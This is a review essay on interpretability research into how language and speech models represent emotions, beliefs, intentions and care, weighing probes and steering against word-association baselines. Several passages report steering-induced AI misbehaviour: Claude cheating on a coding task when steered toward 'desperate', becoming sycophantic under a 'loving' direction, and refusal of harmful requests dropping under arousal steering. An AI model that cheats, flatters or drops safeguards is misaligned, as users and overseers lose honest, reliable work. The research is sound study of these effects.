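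Static vectors closed about half the gap between keywords and language models. They also passed a control that looks demanding, in which sentences about explicitly painless injuries scored well below sentences about painful ones, as they did in the language models.

They did much worse at separating pain from intense positive experiences, with an AUC of only 0.66 to 0.71. Tagliabue and colleagues reported that all their language models made this distinction, but did not publish the scores. The language models have a clear advantage here, which matters because people may use the same intense words to describe both kinds of experience.

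The pain study also shows how a method can make a concept look more distinct than it is. The researchers built the original pain direction by subtracting control sentences that included fear, and its average cosine with the fear direction was only 0.12. When they subtracted neutral sentences instead, the cosine rose to 0.58. With static vectors, it rose from about zero to between 0.54 and 0.61.

### Before the first layer

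A transformer looks up a fixed vector for each token before any layer adds information from the surrounding tokens. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* used these input vectors as a baseline for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 base model. The study averaged them over stories that followed Anthropic's design, then compared the resulting directions with those from a later layer.

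Much of the arrangement was already present in the input vectors. The directions for "afraid" and "scared" had a cosine of 0.96 there, compared with 0.99 in the later layer. The correlation between the first principal component and human valence ratings rose from 0.48 with the input vectors to 0.72 in the later layer, and the correlation between the second component and arousal rose from 0.18 to 0.67.

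The study concludes that the network has to build arousal itself. That may be too strong, since Hollis and colleagues could predict arousal from static vectors by training a regression. It seems more likely that static vectors contain some information about arousal that isn't prominent enough to form a main axis. The later layer's arousal axis was also fragile. Its median correlation with human ratings fell to 0.43 when the researchers used random sets of 27 emotions instead of all 171.

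The same study searched ordinary documents for the passages that activated each emotion direction most strongly. Only 148 of the 3,420 top documents contained the emotion's name, and activity peaked on the name itself in just nine of those. But the top 20 passages for each of 16 fear-related emotions, 320 in all, had only 72 distinct peaks among them, often on words about the body. The researchers compare the group to a single detector for a racing heart. The directions do not simply detect emotion names, but on this evidence some may respond largely to the stock vocabulary of fear.

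### Stories without emotion words

Researchers can also try to write text that conveys an emotion with as few verbal clues as possible. Keeman (2026) released 480 short texts for this purpose in *AIPsy-Affect*. Of these, 192 are vignettes that evoke one of eight emotions without naming it, without using a close synonym, and without including a phrase such as "lost his temper". Each vignette is paired with a neutral text that has the same characters and setting and is about the same length.

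In one vignette about rage, a father finds that his daughter's college fund is empty and that his brother signed for the withdrawals. In the neutral version, the fund has grown and the brother has co-signed the account. Another 48 texts give vivid but unemotional descriptions of things such as a lathe cutting brass, to check that a probe is not just responding to rich description.

*Whether, Not Which* (Keeman, 2026) had already tested a smaller set of 96 vignettes, each paired with a neutral text, on base and instruction-tuned versions of three models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. In all six, linear probes separated emotional from neutral texts almost perfectly, with an AUC of at least 0.999. When Keeman applied the same kind of probe to 24 vivid but unemotional texts, it gave them an average probability of 0.04 of being emotional.

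Identifying which of the eight emotions a vignette conveyed was slightly harder. The AUC ranged from 0.93 to 0.99, compared with 0.999 or more for texts that contained emotion words. Scores fell most for the smallest models. Keeman concludes that models detect emotional content without keywords but partly rely on them to tell which emotion it is.

These results rule out that the probes detect only emotion words, but the probes may still rely on associations with the other words. The father's story mentions a zero balance and a reporting threshold, while its neutral partner mentions automatic deposits and a spreadsheet. Removing "furious" leaves other words associated with betrayal in the story, because a writer can't describe a betrayal without saying what happened.

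Keeman's checks on the larger set point to this problem. VADER, a tool that scores sentiment with a word list, found a significant difference between the emotional and neutral texts. The strongly positive or negative words it recognised included "death" and "died", though none named an emotion. Keeman reasonably classes these as words about the situation, but averaged static word vectors could use them too. Testing those vectors on the matched pairs would show how much of the probes' success they could reproduce.

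Another reason for caution is that the probes succeeded in early layers. In the 8-billion-parameter models, they fully separated emotional from neutral texts by the third or fourth of 32 layers. Anthropic found that early layers did not reflect a dangerous change in dose and represented "not feeling" an emotion much like feeling it. If the same is true of these models, the probes' success in early layers probably depends a good deal on vocabulary.

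Keeman also copied activations from texts with emotion words into the processing of vignettes without them, and defined success as a shift towards the source text's emotion. Copying from a text about a different emotion succeeded in all 17 pairs. Keeman takes this to mean that the activations carried a general signal of emotional importance rather than a particular emotion. But given how success was defined, the result would suggest that they did carry a particular emotion, so it is hard to use as evidence for either view.

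### What an average cannot do

Averaged static word vectors fail several tests that Claude passed. Changing the number in a dose shifts the average by the same amount as if the number were a distance. "Happy, not afraid" and "afraid, not happy" have identical averages, and the average also stays the same if two people in a story swap emotions. Averaged word vectors therefore can't explain Anthropic's results on dose, negation and who feels what. Barenholtz agrees that tests which keep the wording nearly constant are among the best sources of evidence about the model itself.

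A model may beat static vectors by using better associations. Barenholtz examined this possibility using the locations of places. Linear probes on Llama-2-7B explained about 87% of the variation in latitude and longitude, compared with roughly 50% to 59% for the averaged vectors of the words in each place's name. Much of this gap came from distinguishing places that share a name. Static vectors trained for individual Wikipedia articles, which keep such places separate, reached 79% on the places they covered, where Llama reached 89% to 90%. Llama was still more precise, with a typical error of 758 km, compared with 2,448 km for the article vectors.

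There may be a similar middle ground for emotion. A model could learn that a large dose next to "Tylenol" often appears near words about overdoses, which is an association between phrases rather than single words. A rich enough set of these context-dependent associations becomes hard to distinguish from a concept. It is then more useful to test how well the pattern handles new combinations, such as an unfamiliar danger described in cheerful language.

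A model can also have a concept available without relying on it when it writes freely. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) asked 21 language models to list whatever came to mind for abstract nouns. The models gave more word associations than people do and fewer emotions and internal states. Across the nouns, the correlation between the best model's pattern of answers and people's was only 0.38, compared with an estimated correlation of about 0.97 between two groups of people.

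When asked to rate words directly on scales such as emotion, the best model came within about 0.1 of the human ceiling. The models had the information, but when given a free choice, they did not use it as people do. Their answers may also reflect how post-training taught these assistants to write lists, so the results are only indirect evidence about what pretraining produces.

### Could steering work through words?

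A decoding baseline that uses static word vectors can match a probe's accuracy, but it doesn't explain why adding a direction to Claude's activations makes it cheat more often. Steering this way could still work through word associations if the direction mainly makes related words more likely.

Wang, Cowley and colleagues (2026), in *AutoLexSteer*, showed that a direction made from word associations can steer a model. They gave the model lists of clues, such as "wrongdoing, regret, offense, confess" for guilt and "wrongdoing, regret, exposed, blush" for shame, and subtracted its average activations on one kind of list from those on the other. They added such directions to Llama-3.1-8B while it completed sentences. A separate model scored how far each completion had shifted towards the target word's meaning, from 0 (no change) to 2 (a clear shift). The average score was 1.28 for sentences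 that already suggested the target word, 0.66 for sentences that suggested the related word, and 0.18 for unrelated sentences.

Directions made from the model's static input vectors scored 0.43 on the sentences that suggested the target, about a third as high, and reduced the text's fluency more. This suggests that effective steering needs information the model computes from context. The comparison puts static vectors at some disadvantage, though, because Wang and colleagues inserted them at the eleventh layer, where the model may arrange the same information differently.

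*Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* proposes that emotional steering affects how often a model refuses by making particular words more or less likely. In Llama 3.1-8B, "I can't" appeared in 77% of refusals and in none of the replies that complied. Steering towards higher arousal made typical refusal words less likely at the start of a reply, and the refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 86.5% to 59.5%.

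To test whether the words were responsible, the researchers froze the scores of 21 typical words at their values for the first token of the reply. The refusal rate fell from 86.5% to 26% without steering, and from 90% to 44% with mild steering towards low arousal. The researchers conclude that steering works through these words, but say it may also work in other ways.

The figures support only part of that conclusion. Refusal clearly depends on the words, but freezing the scores did not remove the effect of steering. The gap between the steered and unsteered rates grew from 3.5 to 18 percentage points. Steering could already have changed the scores before they were frozen, and the freeze disrupted ordinary refusals so badly that the effect of steering is hard to isolate.

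Steering a model along a random direction can also shift the odds of words. Khan and colleagues steered two Qwen models along a direction from negative to positive emotion. This changed the odds of "positive" against "negative" less than the most effective of 50 random directions did. After they removed the components common in neutral text, the emotion direction had a larger effect than any of the random ones. Researchers therefore need to compare a steering result with the effects of other directions at the same strength.

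Emotion directions derived from images avoid one part of the problem, since the images need not contain words. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) added such directions to three models that accept images. The name of the matching emotion became more probable, and the names of the others became less probable on average. But because the experiment measured the probability of these names, it can't show whether a direction does more than promote the matching name.

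Anything that affects a language model's output does so by changing the probabilities of words, but a mere word association promotes much the same words in every setting. That explains some results well, including a shift in the tone of a sentence or in the odds of opening with "I can't". It explains Anthropic's coding experiment poorly. Steering towards "desperate" led Claude to write a shortcut formula, sometimes with calm and methodical reasoning, which a fixed preference for words like "urgent" and "bankrupt" doesn't readily produce. A direct test would add the same preferences only when the model chooses each word, without changing its earlier processing, and check whether it still cheats more often.

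### Matching tests to claims

Control comparisons change how much each kind of test supports the four claims about what it means for a model to "have" a concept. These claims range from the concept being decodable to the concept governing the model's own behavior.

| Test | What success supports |
|---|---|
| A probe works on text that avoids emotion words | The information is decodable, but word associations may be enough to explain it |
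| The probe clearly beats static vectors on the same text | The model adds information, though it may be a richer set of associations |
| Activity changes correctly when the meaning changes but the words barely do | The representation generalises beyond particular words |
| Steering changes tone or word choice more than comparable random directions do | The model can use the direction, which may still represent associations |
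| Steering changes the assistant's decisions in a way that promoting related words can't explain | The direction affects the assistant's own conduct in the situations tested |

A direction that represents only word associations can still change what a model writes, so successful steering doesn't show that the direction generalises. To show that a concept of desperation governs an assistant's behaviour, researchers need evidence of both steering and generalisation for the same direction. Anthropic has some evidence of each for its emotion directions in Claude, but the dose test of generalisation concerned "terrified", while the strongest steering results on misconduct concerned "desperate" and "calm".

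## Measurement and intervention: belief, intention and care

Researchers can test belief more cleanly than emotion, because a short story can specify exactly what a character believes and make that belief false. Stories rarely specify intentions as clearly, which makes them harder to test. Care is harder still, because the word can mean either knowing what is good for someone or being inclined to bring it about.

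### The false-belief task

In 1983, the psychologists Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced the false-belief task to find out when children begin to understand that other people can be wrong. In the best-known version, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. A child who says that Sally will look in the basket has kept Sally's belief separate from the facts.

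Language models pass many written versions of this task. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a study by Michal Kosinski in which a research assistant wrote forty new stories, so that models could not have memorised them. GPT-4 solved about as many as a six-year-old does. Tomer Ullman responded by making small changes to the stories. In one standard story, a character finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and wrongly expects chocolate. When Ullman made the bag transparent, so that the character could see the popcorn, GPT-3.5 often still predicted that the character would expect chocolate.

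Some later models failed on harder variations. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) cites a test using stories selected as likely to cause errors, on which GPT-4o scored 9% and Llama-3.1-70B scored zero. The paper also notes that adults sometimes fail altered versions. Right and wrong answers alone therefore can't show how a model solves the task.

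### Separate probes for the character and the reader

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) looked for the two points of view inside Mistral-7B-Instruct. In one story, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version and misses it in the other. The researchers added a statement, such as "The milk pitcher contains oat milk", and recorded the output of every attention head at the last token. They trained one set of probes to predict whether the statement was true as far as Noor knew, and another to predict whether it was true for a reader who knew everything.

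Many attention heads carried information about the reader's view. For Noor's view, most heads were no more accurate than chance, but a group in the middle layers was more than 80% accurate.

The researchers also steered these heads while the model answered questions about characters' beliefs. The most effective direction pointed towards "true for the character and false for the reader". Steering along it raised Mistral's accuracy on false-belief stories from 33% to 66%, while accuracy on true-belief stories fell from 95% to 85%. The share of stories the model got right in both versions rose from 31% to 58%, so steering did more than make it favour outdated answers. Random directions had almost no effect.

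The result was weaker in a second model, DeepSeek-7B, where steering mostly replaced one kind of error with another. False-belief accuracy rose from 47% to 74%, but true-belief accuracy fell from 73% to 63%, and the share of stories the model got right in both versions hardly changed, from 37% to 38%.

The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes later work by Bortoletto and colleagues, which found that larger and instruction-tuned models represent beliefs better. The representation of the reader's view was fairly stable, but the representation of a character's view shifted with changes to the prompt that should not have mattered. This may help explain why small changes to a story can cause wrong answers.

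### How a model looks up a belief

A probe shows where a network holds information about a belief but not how the network computes it. In *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) traced the whole computation for simple two-character stories. In a typical story, Bob fills one container with beer, Carla fills another with coffee, and the model is asked what Carla believes her container holds.

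The researchers found a repeated operation that they call a lookback. The network makes two copies of a label. One copy, the "address", stays next to information that may be useful later, and the other, the "pointer", goes to where the network will need that information. Attention then matches the pointer to the address and retrieves the information.

In Llama-3-70B-Instruct, the computation has four stages:

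1. **Labelling (layers 20–34).** The network labels each character and object by order of appearance. Bob is the first character and Carla is the second.
2. **Storing (layers 33–38).** At the word "coffee", the network stores the labels for Carla and her container, along with a label that marks coffee as the second drink.
3. **Finding the right drink (around layer 34).** The question mentions Carla and her container. Copies of their labels reach the last token, match the labels stored at "coffee", and retrieve the label "second drink".
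4. **Retrieving the word (layers 52–56).** The network matches "second drink" to its address at "coffee" and brings back the word itself.

Their best evidence comes from a test in which the predicted answer was one the model gave in neither original run. They wrote a second story with new drinks and the characters in the opposite order, so that the correct answer was "tea", the first drink mentioned. They then copied the activations at its last token into the run on the original story. Copying from layers after 56 changed the answer from "coffee" to "tea", because the network had already retrieved the word by then. Copying from layers 34 to 52 changed it to "beer", the first drink in the original story, so those activations must have carried a label meaning "first drink".

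The network uses another lookback when a sentence states that one character can observe another. It labels that sentence, then uses the label to bring information about the observed character into its answer about the observer. The researchers are less certain exactly what information this step retrieves.

The main mechanism also appeared in two other models and in a second collection of stories. But the experiment included only stories whose questions the models already answered correctly, so it doesn't explain their failures. The labels also aren't specific to minds, since a network can use them for any text with several people or things in it.

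In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) found a similar division of labour in three models, including base versions. They used contexts such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." They copied small parts of the network's activity from one run to another and found a set of directions that controlled which colour the model gave for Anna's belief. The same directions controlled its answer about the real colour 87% to 95% as effectively, so the directions stored the colour without marking whether it was the one Anna believed or the real one.

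Other directions, active at the end of the question, selected Anna's version or the real one. Removing the belief-selecting directions from OLMo-2-7B reduced its accuracy on belief questions from 96% to zero. Removing random directions made almost no difference.

Even so, a probe applied to the colour word in one of the Qwen models distinguished the sentence about belief from the one about reality with perfect accuracy. The model encoded the difference, but the directions that controlled the colour did not depend on it.

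The base-model results are also the best evidence here that pretraining alone can produce mechanisms for separating belief from reality. The models needed a few worked examples in the prompt to answer both kinds of question reliably, but they received no further training.

### Beliefs, photographs and Python

Sally's belief about the marble resembles a photograph taken before Anne moved it, because both preserve an earlier state of the world. Sahin and colleagues asked whether a model uses the same parts to process both, and added a third case from computer programming.

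In the belief stories, Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue and leaves before its owner drives it to Juniper Lane. In the matching photograph stories, someone photographs the truck before it moves. The programming version uses Python lists. After `b = a.copy()`, `b` keeps its old values when `a` changes. After `b = a`, both names refer to the same list, so `b` changes too. In each case, the model has to answer with either the old value or the current one.

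The researchers worked mainly with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which has 1,920 attention heads. They copied one head's output on one prompt into the model's run on a matched prompt, then measured how much this shifted the model's preference between the two possible answers. Some pairs of prompts differed only in whether the belief, photograph or list was out of date. Others differed only in the correct answer, and a third group differed in both.

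The heads that responded to a mismatch with the world were mostly in layers 29 to 35, and those that retrieved the answer were mostly in layers 36 to 46. When both things changed at once, the sum of their separate effects predicted the combined effects almost perfectly (*r* = 0.98). The network seems to detect the mismatch, then use the result to select what to retrieve.

The mismatch heads were largely the same in all three tasks. Their effects correlated at 0.90 between the belief and code tasks, 0.85 between photographs and code, and 0.76 between belief and photographs.

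The researchers used steering to test whether the shared heads also used a shared signal. They selected 22 heads using the belief stories. For each task, they calculated a direction, which is the average difference in those heads' outputs between prompts with and without a mismatch. They then added this direction while the model worked on the same task or a different one. The table gives each effect as a percentage of the effect of the task's own direction.

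| Task the model was answering | Direction from beliefs | Direction from photographs | Direction from code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 100% | 111% | 75% |
| Photographs | 68% | 100% | 23% |
| Code | 36% | 39% | 100% |

On belief questions, the photograph direction shifted the model's preference by 23.2 logits, the belief direction by 20.9 and the code direction by 15.6. The logit difference between two answers is the natural logarithm of their odds, so a shift of 20 multiplies the odds by nearly 500 million. All three directions were strong enough to reverse almost any preference, and the small advantage for photographs probably means little. When the researchers gave each head another head's direction, the effect almost disappeared.

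The transfer was uneven. Directions from code moved answers about photographs only 23% as far as photograph directions did, so the heads also carry information specific to each task. Sahin and colleagues acknowledge that the model may have other mechanisms that handle only beliefs. They used only three story templates and studied two models, both post-trained.

A social ability can therefore rest partly on computations that aren't specifically social. Next-token prediction favors such computations because stories, news reports and computer programs all contain old and current versions of the same thing, and one computation that handles them all can lower the loss on each. In people, by contrast, neuroscientists have found that a region called the right temporoparietal junction responds more strongly to false beliefs than to outdated photographs.

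This affects what researchers can infer from a "belief" probe, although it doesn't make the model's answers about Alice less correct. A probe trained only on stories about mistaken people might respond the same way to an old photograph or a copied list, so researchers need to test it on these before concluding it detects a state of mind.

### What the sender of a message wants

There is less evidence on intention than on belief. Several teams have traced how various networks represent a character's beliefs separately from reality, but researchers have yet to trace how a network infers what someone is trying to do. One difficulty is that the same action can fit many intentions. A story can establish what Sally believes by describing what she saw, but if she gives someone a gift, she may be showing kindness, apologizing or offering a bribe.

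Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, compared two versions of a message in which someone shares a finished project, such as a birdhouse, with an assistant. The sender wants recognition in one version and criticism in the other. Both versions end with the same words, and only the preceding sentence shows what the sender wants. For example, one sender is proud of the work and seldom shares it, while another asks for blunt comments before publishing.

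Kwon wrote eight phrasings for each intention and tested each probe on phrasings it had not been trained on. In Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the probe was right 74% of the time at layer 6 and every time at layer 24. A classifier that only counted words was right 48% of the time, about the same as guessing. Probes on the base versions of two models reached 99% accuracy, so pretraining had already produced the information.

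The word-counting baseline is easy to beat, however, because it treats "flaws" and "faults" as unrelated. A baseline of averaged static word vectors would better test whether the probe detected an intention or just the general vocabulary of criticism.

In a harder version, the sender never stated a preference. Mentioning a birthday present for a parent suggested that the sender wanted appreciation, and mentioning a piece for a professional portfolio suggested that they wanted scrutiny. Probes on six models identified the intention 87% to 95% of the time, compared with 65% for word counts. Messages about presents also sound warmer than messages about portfolios, so Kwon trained probes on emotionally warm messages and tested them on neutral ones. Accuracy fell to between 63% and 83%. Intention was therefore not identical to warmth, but the probes' accuracy depended partly on the setting.

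The models did not always act on this information. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct offered unrequested feedback to 35% of the people who wanted recognition, and steering it towards "wants recognition" reduced that share to 2%. Steering also substantially improved two other models. The remaining three seldom gave unrequested feedback even without steering.

It is less clear what the steering changed. When Kwon applied the same direction to the model's replies to people who had asked for criticism, the share containing feedback fell from 77% to 7% in one Qwen model and from 80% to 12% in another. The direction might represent the sender's intention, in which case steering would override the request, or it might simply suppress criticism. Kwon favours the first explanation because the direction was almost at right angles to one calculated from whether the model's replies offered feedback. That is useful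 evidence, but Kwon estimated the second direction from a fairly small and unbalanced set of replies.

Another contrast was between senders who wanted support with a problem and senders who wanted a solution. Probes could tell them apart 71% to 86% of the time, but steering along the learned direction worked no better than steering along random ones. On this evidence, models can represent what a person wants from a message, but only the contrast between recognition and criticism gives much reason to think they use that representation.

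### Why the doctor reported a colleague

A model may also need to infer the motive behind someone's past action. Wu and Shi (2026), in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, studied this with a story about a doctor who learns that a colleague is billing an insurer for services never provided. The doctor stays silent or reports the fraud to the clinic, the authorities or a newspaper. People in earlier studies had rated how much the doctor acted out of duty, concern for others, self-interest or a wish to harm the colleague.

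When the doctor reported the fraud, Google's Gemma 4 12B rated the doctor higher than people did on concern for others, and lower on self-interest and intent to harm. Four Claude models showed the same pattern.

Malice might be missing from Gemma's ratings because the model doesn't represent a malicious motive. Or it might represent one and leave it out of the rating, perhaps because post-training discouraged such accusations. To find out, Wu and Shi wrote 70 everyday events, each in four versions that differed only in the stated motive, and trained a probe for each motive. They put the probe's reading and the model's own rating on a common scale, where 1 is the level for texts that state the motive and 0 is the level for texts that state an opposing one.

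| Motive | Probe, reported to clinic | Rating, reported to clinic | Probe, reported to authorities | Rating, reported to authorities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty | 0.69 | 1.18 | 0.66 | 1.26 |
| Concern for others | 0.05 | 0.79 | 0.08 | 0.75 |
| Self-interest | −0.11 | −0.15 | −0.15 | −0.17 |
| Intent to harm | 0.10 | −0.02 | 0.16 | 0.01 |

The probe readings and the model's ratings roughly agreed for self-interest and intent to harm, so there was no sign that the model represented a suspicion that its ratings left out. For duty and concern for others, the ratings were much higher than the probe readings. Wu and Shi conclude that the model reports more virtue than it represents internally.

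Wu and Shi's own checks make the part about virtue less certain. Adding a sentence that gave the doctor a grudge raised the probe reading and the rating for intent to harm by similar amounts. But when they made the two doctors rivals for a job, the rating for self-interest rose by 0.50 and the probe reading by only 0.03. The model had clearly used information that this probe missed, and the probe might also miss information about concern for others. Wu and Shi accept that a reading near zero rules out only a signal along the direction they measured.

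The model could also attribute malice when the story included a motive. In a similar story about an insurance employee, between 8.5% and 16.3% of people's written explanations mentioned a wish to harm or embarrass colleagues, depending on what the employee did, compared with at most 1% of Gemma's completions. When the researchers added a grudge to the story, Gemma's share rose to between 55% and 93%.

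Steering the model towards intent to harm raised its ratings for both intent to harm and self-interest to about the human level. Wu and Shi therefore say that steering acts on whether a motive is good or bad, not on single motives. But the rating for concern for others also rose, which a simple contrast between good and bad doesn't explain. The probes distinguish four motives better than steering does.

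A model that can interpret a motive in a finished story may still fail to discover one in conversation. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked o3, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025, to persuade a simple computer program to choose one of three policies. The program changed its choice only when it received facts relevant to its assigned values. When told what the program knew and valued, o3 did very well, but when it had to find this out by asking, it did no better than chance. People did moderately well in both conditions.

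When the targets were people, o3 was more persuasive than human persuaders, but the difference was significant only when o3 had information about the target's knowledge and values. It could presumably succeed through general rhetorical skill without working out what each person wanted. These results concern one older model and don't reveal what it represented internally, but they show why success at a social task is weak evidence that a model understands someone's aims.

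### Human wellbeing in text embeddings

Caring for someone competently requires some idea of what makes their life better or worse. In *Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in LLM Embeddings* (2023), Freire, Tan and Emmons of FAR AI, an AI safety organisation, looked for this knowledge in text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent whole passages. They used pairs of short scenarios that people had ranked by pleasantness. In one pair, someone buys a toothbrush, and its bristles feel soft in one scenario and hurt their gums in the other.

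The more successful version of their method compared the scenarios directly. With some prompts, the researchers put both scenarios into one sentence, such as "S is more pleasant than T", and then swapped them. If *H* is the embedding, they calculated

*d* = *H*(S, T) − *H*(T, S).

The subtraction removes whatever stays the same when the scenarios swap places. The researchers then took the first principal component of these differences without using labels. They needed the human rankings only to tell which end of that component meant "more pleasant".

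With OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002, this one line predicted the human ranking 73.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. BERT-large, an older language model from Google, reached 74.6% after supervised training on the full set of labelled examples. Embedding each scenario separately reached at most 68.4%.

The most prominent difference between the embeddings matched human judgements impressively well. But 73.7% was the best result from 14 embedding models and several prompts, so it probably overstates what a typical combination of model and prompt would achieve. Prompts that ask about pleasantness also specify which difference matters.

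Freire and colleagues conclude that the knowledge came "purely from self-supervised learning", but that depends on how OpenAI trained the embedding model, which their article doesn't explain. Developers commonly build embedding models by starting with a pretrained language model and then using contrastive training on pairs of related texts. Some of those pairs occur naturally, such as a title and its article, but others may come from human judgements about which sentences mean the same thing. The study therefore shows that the embeddings contained information about wellbeing without the model being trained on this particular task, but it can't show that the information came from next-token prediction alone.

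"Wellbeing" also overstates what the test measured. Soft bristles and sore gums differ in valence, and even static word vectors capture much of that difference. A person's wellbeing can depend on an unpleasant operation or a friend's unwelcome advice, and a direction for momentary pleasantness would get such cases wrong.

### Directions for moral concepts

Freire and colleagues built partly on work by Schramowski and colleagues, who in 2021 reported a "moral dimension" in BERT. Later studies have tried to separate care from other moral concerns. Many use moral foundations theory, which divides morality into areas such as care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity.

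In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) examined seven models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version. They averaged activations on short moral scenarios to find a direction for each moral foundation, then tested the directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled. The directions distinguished the foundations in ways that matched human judgements, and steering along them shifted the models' moral judgements. They conclude that this structure emerges during pretraining and that post-training alters parts of it.

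Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, trained probes for six moral foundations on three base models. The six directions had an average cosine of about 0.26, whereas they would have been nearly parallel if the models had only a general detector for moral subjects. The average was still far above the 0.013 for a matched set of non-moral concepts, so the moral directions had something in common. This might be morality or, as Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges, the emotional force of moral subjects. Each probe also had 2,049 parameters and only 64 training examples, so the exact angles are uncertain.

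The same study included dilemmas, such as one in which a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following the rules would mean hours more agony. The direction for each type of dilemma was partly within the plane formed by its two foundations, such as care and authority, but mostly outside it. A model may therefore represent a conflict between two moral concerns not just as a combination of the two.

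Moral foundations theory treats care and harm as one subject, so neither study's "care" direction should be mistaken for kindness. Reblitz-Richardson's probe separates sentences about that subject from neutral ones, so an account of cruelty could score as high as an account of nursing. A direction like this can show that a model recognises when someone's welfare is at stake, but not whether the model favours helping or hurting that person.

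### Knowing what helps and being disposed to help

Suppose an agent chooses among actions by giving each one a score:

score = *w* × *u* + other considerations,

where *u* is the agent's estimate of how much the action would benefit someone, and *w* is the weight it gives to that benefit. A caring agent has a positive *w*. An indifferent agent has a *w* of zero, and a cruel one has a negative *w*. All three can have exactly the same *u*. A torturer and a nurse may agree completely about what hurts.

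A language model need not contain separate parts for *u* and *w*, but the distinction helps in interpreting the evidence. Probes for wellbeing and moral subjects test for something like *u*, and even a perfect probe for *u* would provide no information about *w*. The theory of next-token prediction also gives more reason to expect *u* than a positive *w*. A model must represent what would hurt a character in order to predict both the rescuer and the villain, but the training objective doesn't reward it for favoring either.

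Steering makes it harder to separate the weight a model gives to harm (*w*) from its judgement of the harm. If steering makes a model more willing to take a harmful action, the model may be giving less weight to harm, or it may no longer recognise that the action is harmful, as may have happened with Claude under strong "blissful" steering. To isolate *w*, researchers would have to check that the model's judgement of the harm stayed the same while its choices changed.

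A model can also estimate what someone wants but fail to act on that estimate. Kwon's smallest Qwen model did this when it criticised projects whose makers wanted recognition. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) found a related gap in agents navigating a simple grid. Relevant information could remain available inside the model even when the agent acted badly. Editing the agents' written reasoning changed their preferred actions much more than editing a hidden pattern that predicted how decisive they would be.

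Giving people what they want is not always good for them. Someone who built an unsafe birdhouse ladder may hope for praise but need a warning. Anthropic's "loving" direction made Claude more sycophantic, which suggests that a model can become warmer while becoming worse at giving such warnings. Whether an assistant cares about someone, in the sense of giving weight to their interests, depends on what it chooses when helping them conflicts with pleasing them or with finishing its task.

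## Models trained on speech, images and video

A language model learns from text, in which people have already put their feelings and motives into words. A network trained only on photographs has no words to learn from, so comparing the two could show how much of a social concept comes from the training objective and how much from human language. Speech falls in between, because a recording carries both words and tone of voice. Clean comparisons are scarce because most available models also differ in size, design and quantity of data. Nearly all the evidence concerns what researchers can decode from a model, not what the model uses.

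### Tone of voice and spoken words

Facebook's speech model wav2vec 2.0 learns by masked prediction on recordings without transcripts. To find out what such a model learns about emotion, researchers ask people to rate recordings for valence, arousal and dominance (how much in control the speaker sounds), then try to predict the ratings from the model's activations.

In speech models, arousal is easier to read than valence. Triantafyllopoulos, Wagner and colleagues (2022), in *Probing Speech Emotion Recognition Transformers for Linguistic Knowledge*, froze a large version of wav2vec 2.0 and trained a simple output layer on rated podcast recordings. Its agreement with the raters, where 1 is perfect, was 0.70 for arousal and no more than 0.59 for valence. The two dimensions also seem to draw on different layers of a network. *Leveraging Semantic Information for Efficient Self-Supervised Emotion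 Recognition with Audio-Textual Distilled Models* (2023) trained a weighted combination of the layers of HuBERT, a similar model. Layers up to the fourth mattered most for arousal, while deeper layers mattered more for valence.

Early layers of speech models mostly represent properties of the sound, and later layers represent more about the words, so valence may depend on what the speaker says. To test this, Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues transcribed the podcasts automatically and had a speech synthesiser read the transcripts in a neutral voice. This removed the speaker's tone but kept most of the words. They ran these recordings through the frozen model and through a version whose layers they had fine-tuned on the human ratings.

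On speech synthesised from transcripts, the fine-tuned model's score for arousal fell from 0.75 to 0.04, while its score for valence fell only from 0.63 to 0.39, even though the transcripts had a word error rate of about 35%. The frozen model scored 0.02 or less on both dimensions. *Dawn of the transformer era in speech emotion recognition* (Wagner, Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues, 2022) had already reported the same difference between arousal and valence with another synthesiser.

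So the fine-tuned model uses words to judge valence, but it learned to do so from human ratings. The frozen model's failure surprised the researchers, because the same pretrained network needs little extra training to transcribe speech. The network may still have had the information, because the output layer read only the network's last layer, and the last layers of wav2vec 2.0 go back to representing the sound itself. Li, Mohamied and colleagues (2022), in *Exploration of A Self-Supervised Speech Model*, found that the middle layer alone was as good for recognising emotion as an average of all the layers, while the last layer was sometimes the worst. A fairer test would probe the middle layers and train the probe on neutral voices, so that it couldn't rely on tone.

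Even the fine-tuned model's use of words was shallow. Negation lowered its valence score for positive phrases, as it should, but also slightly lowered the score for negative ones, so a phrase like "not dreadful" scored no higher than "dreadful". Only the drop for neutral phrases was statistically significant. In the podcasts, recordings with more negations had slightly lower valence ratings (a correlation of −0.14), and Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues suspect that the model learned this association. Claude and GPT-2, which learned from text, handled negation better.

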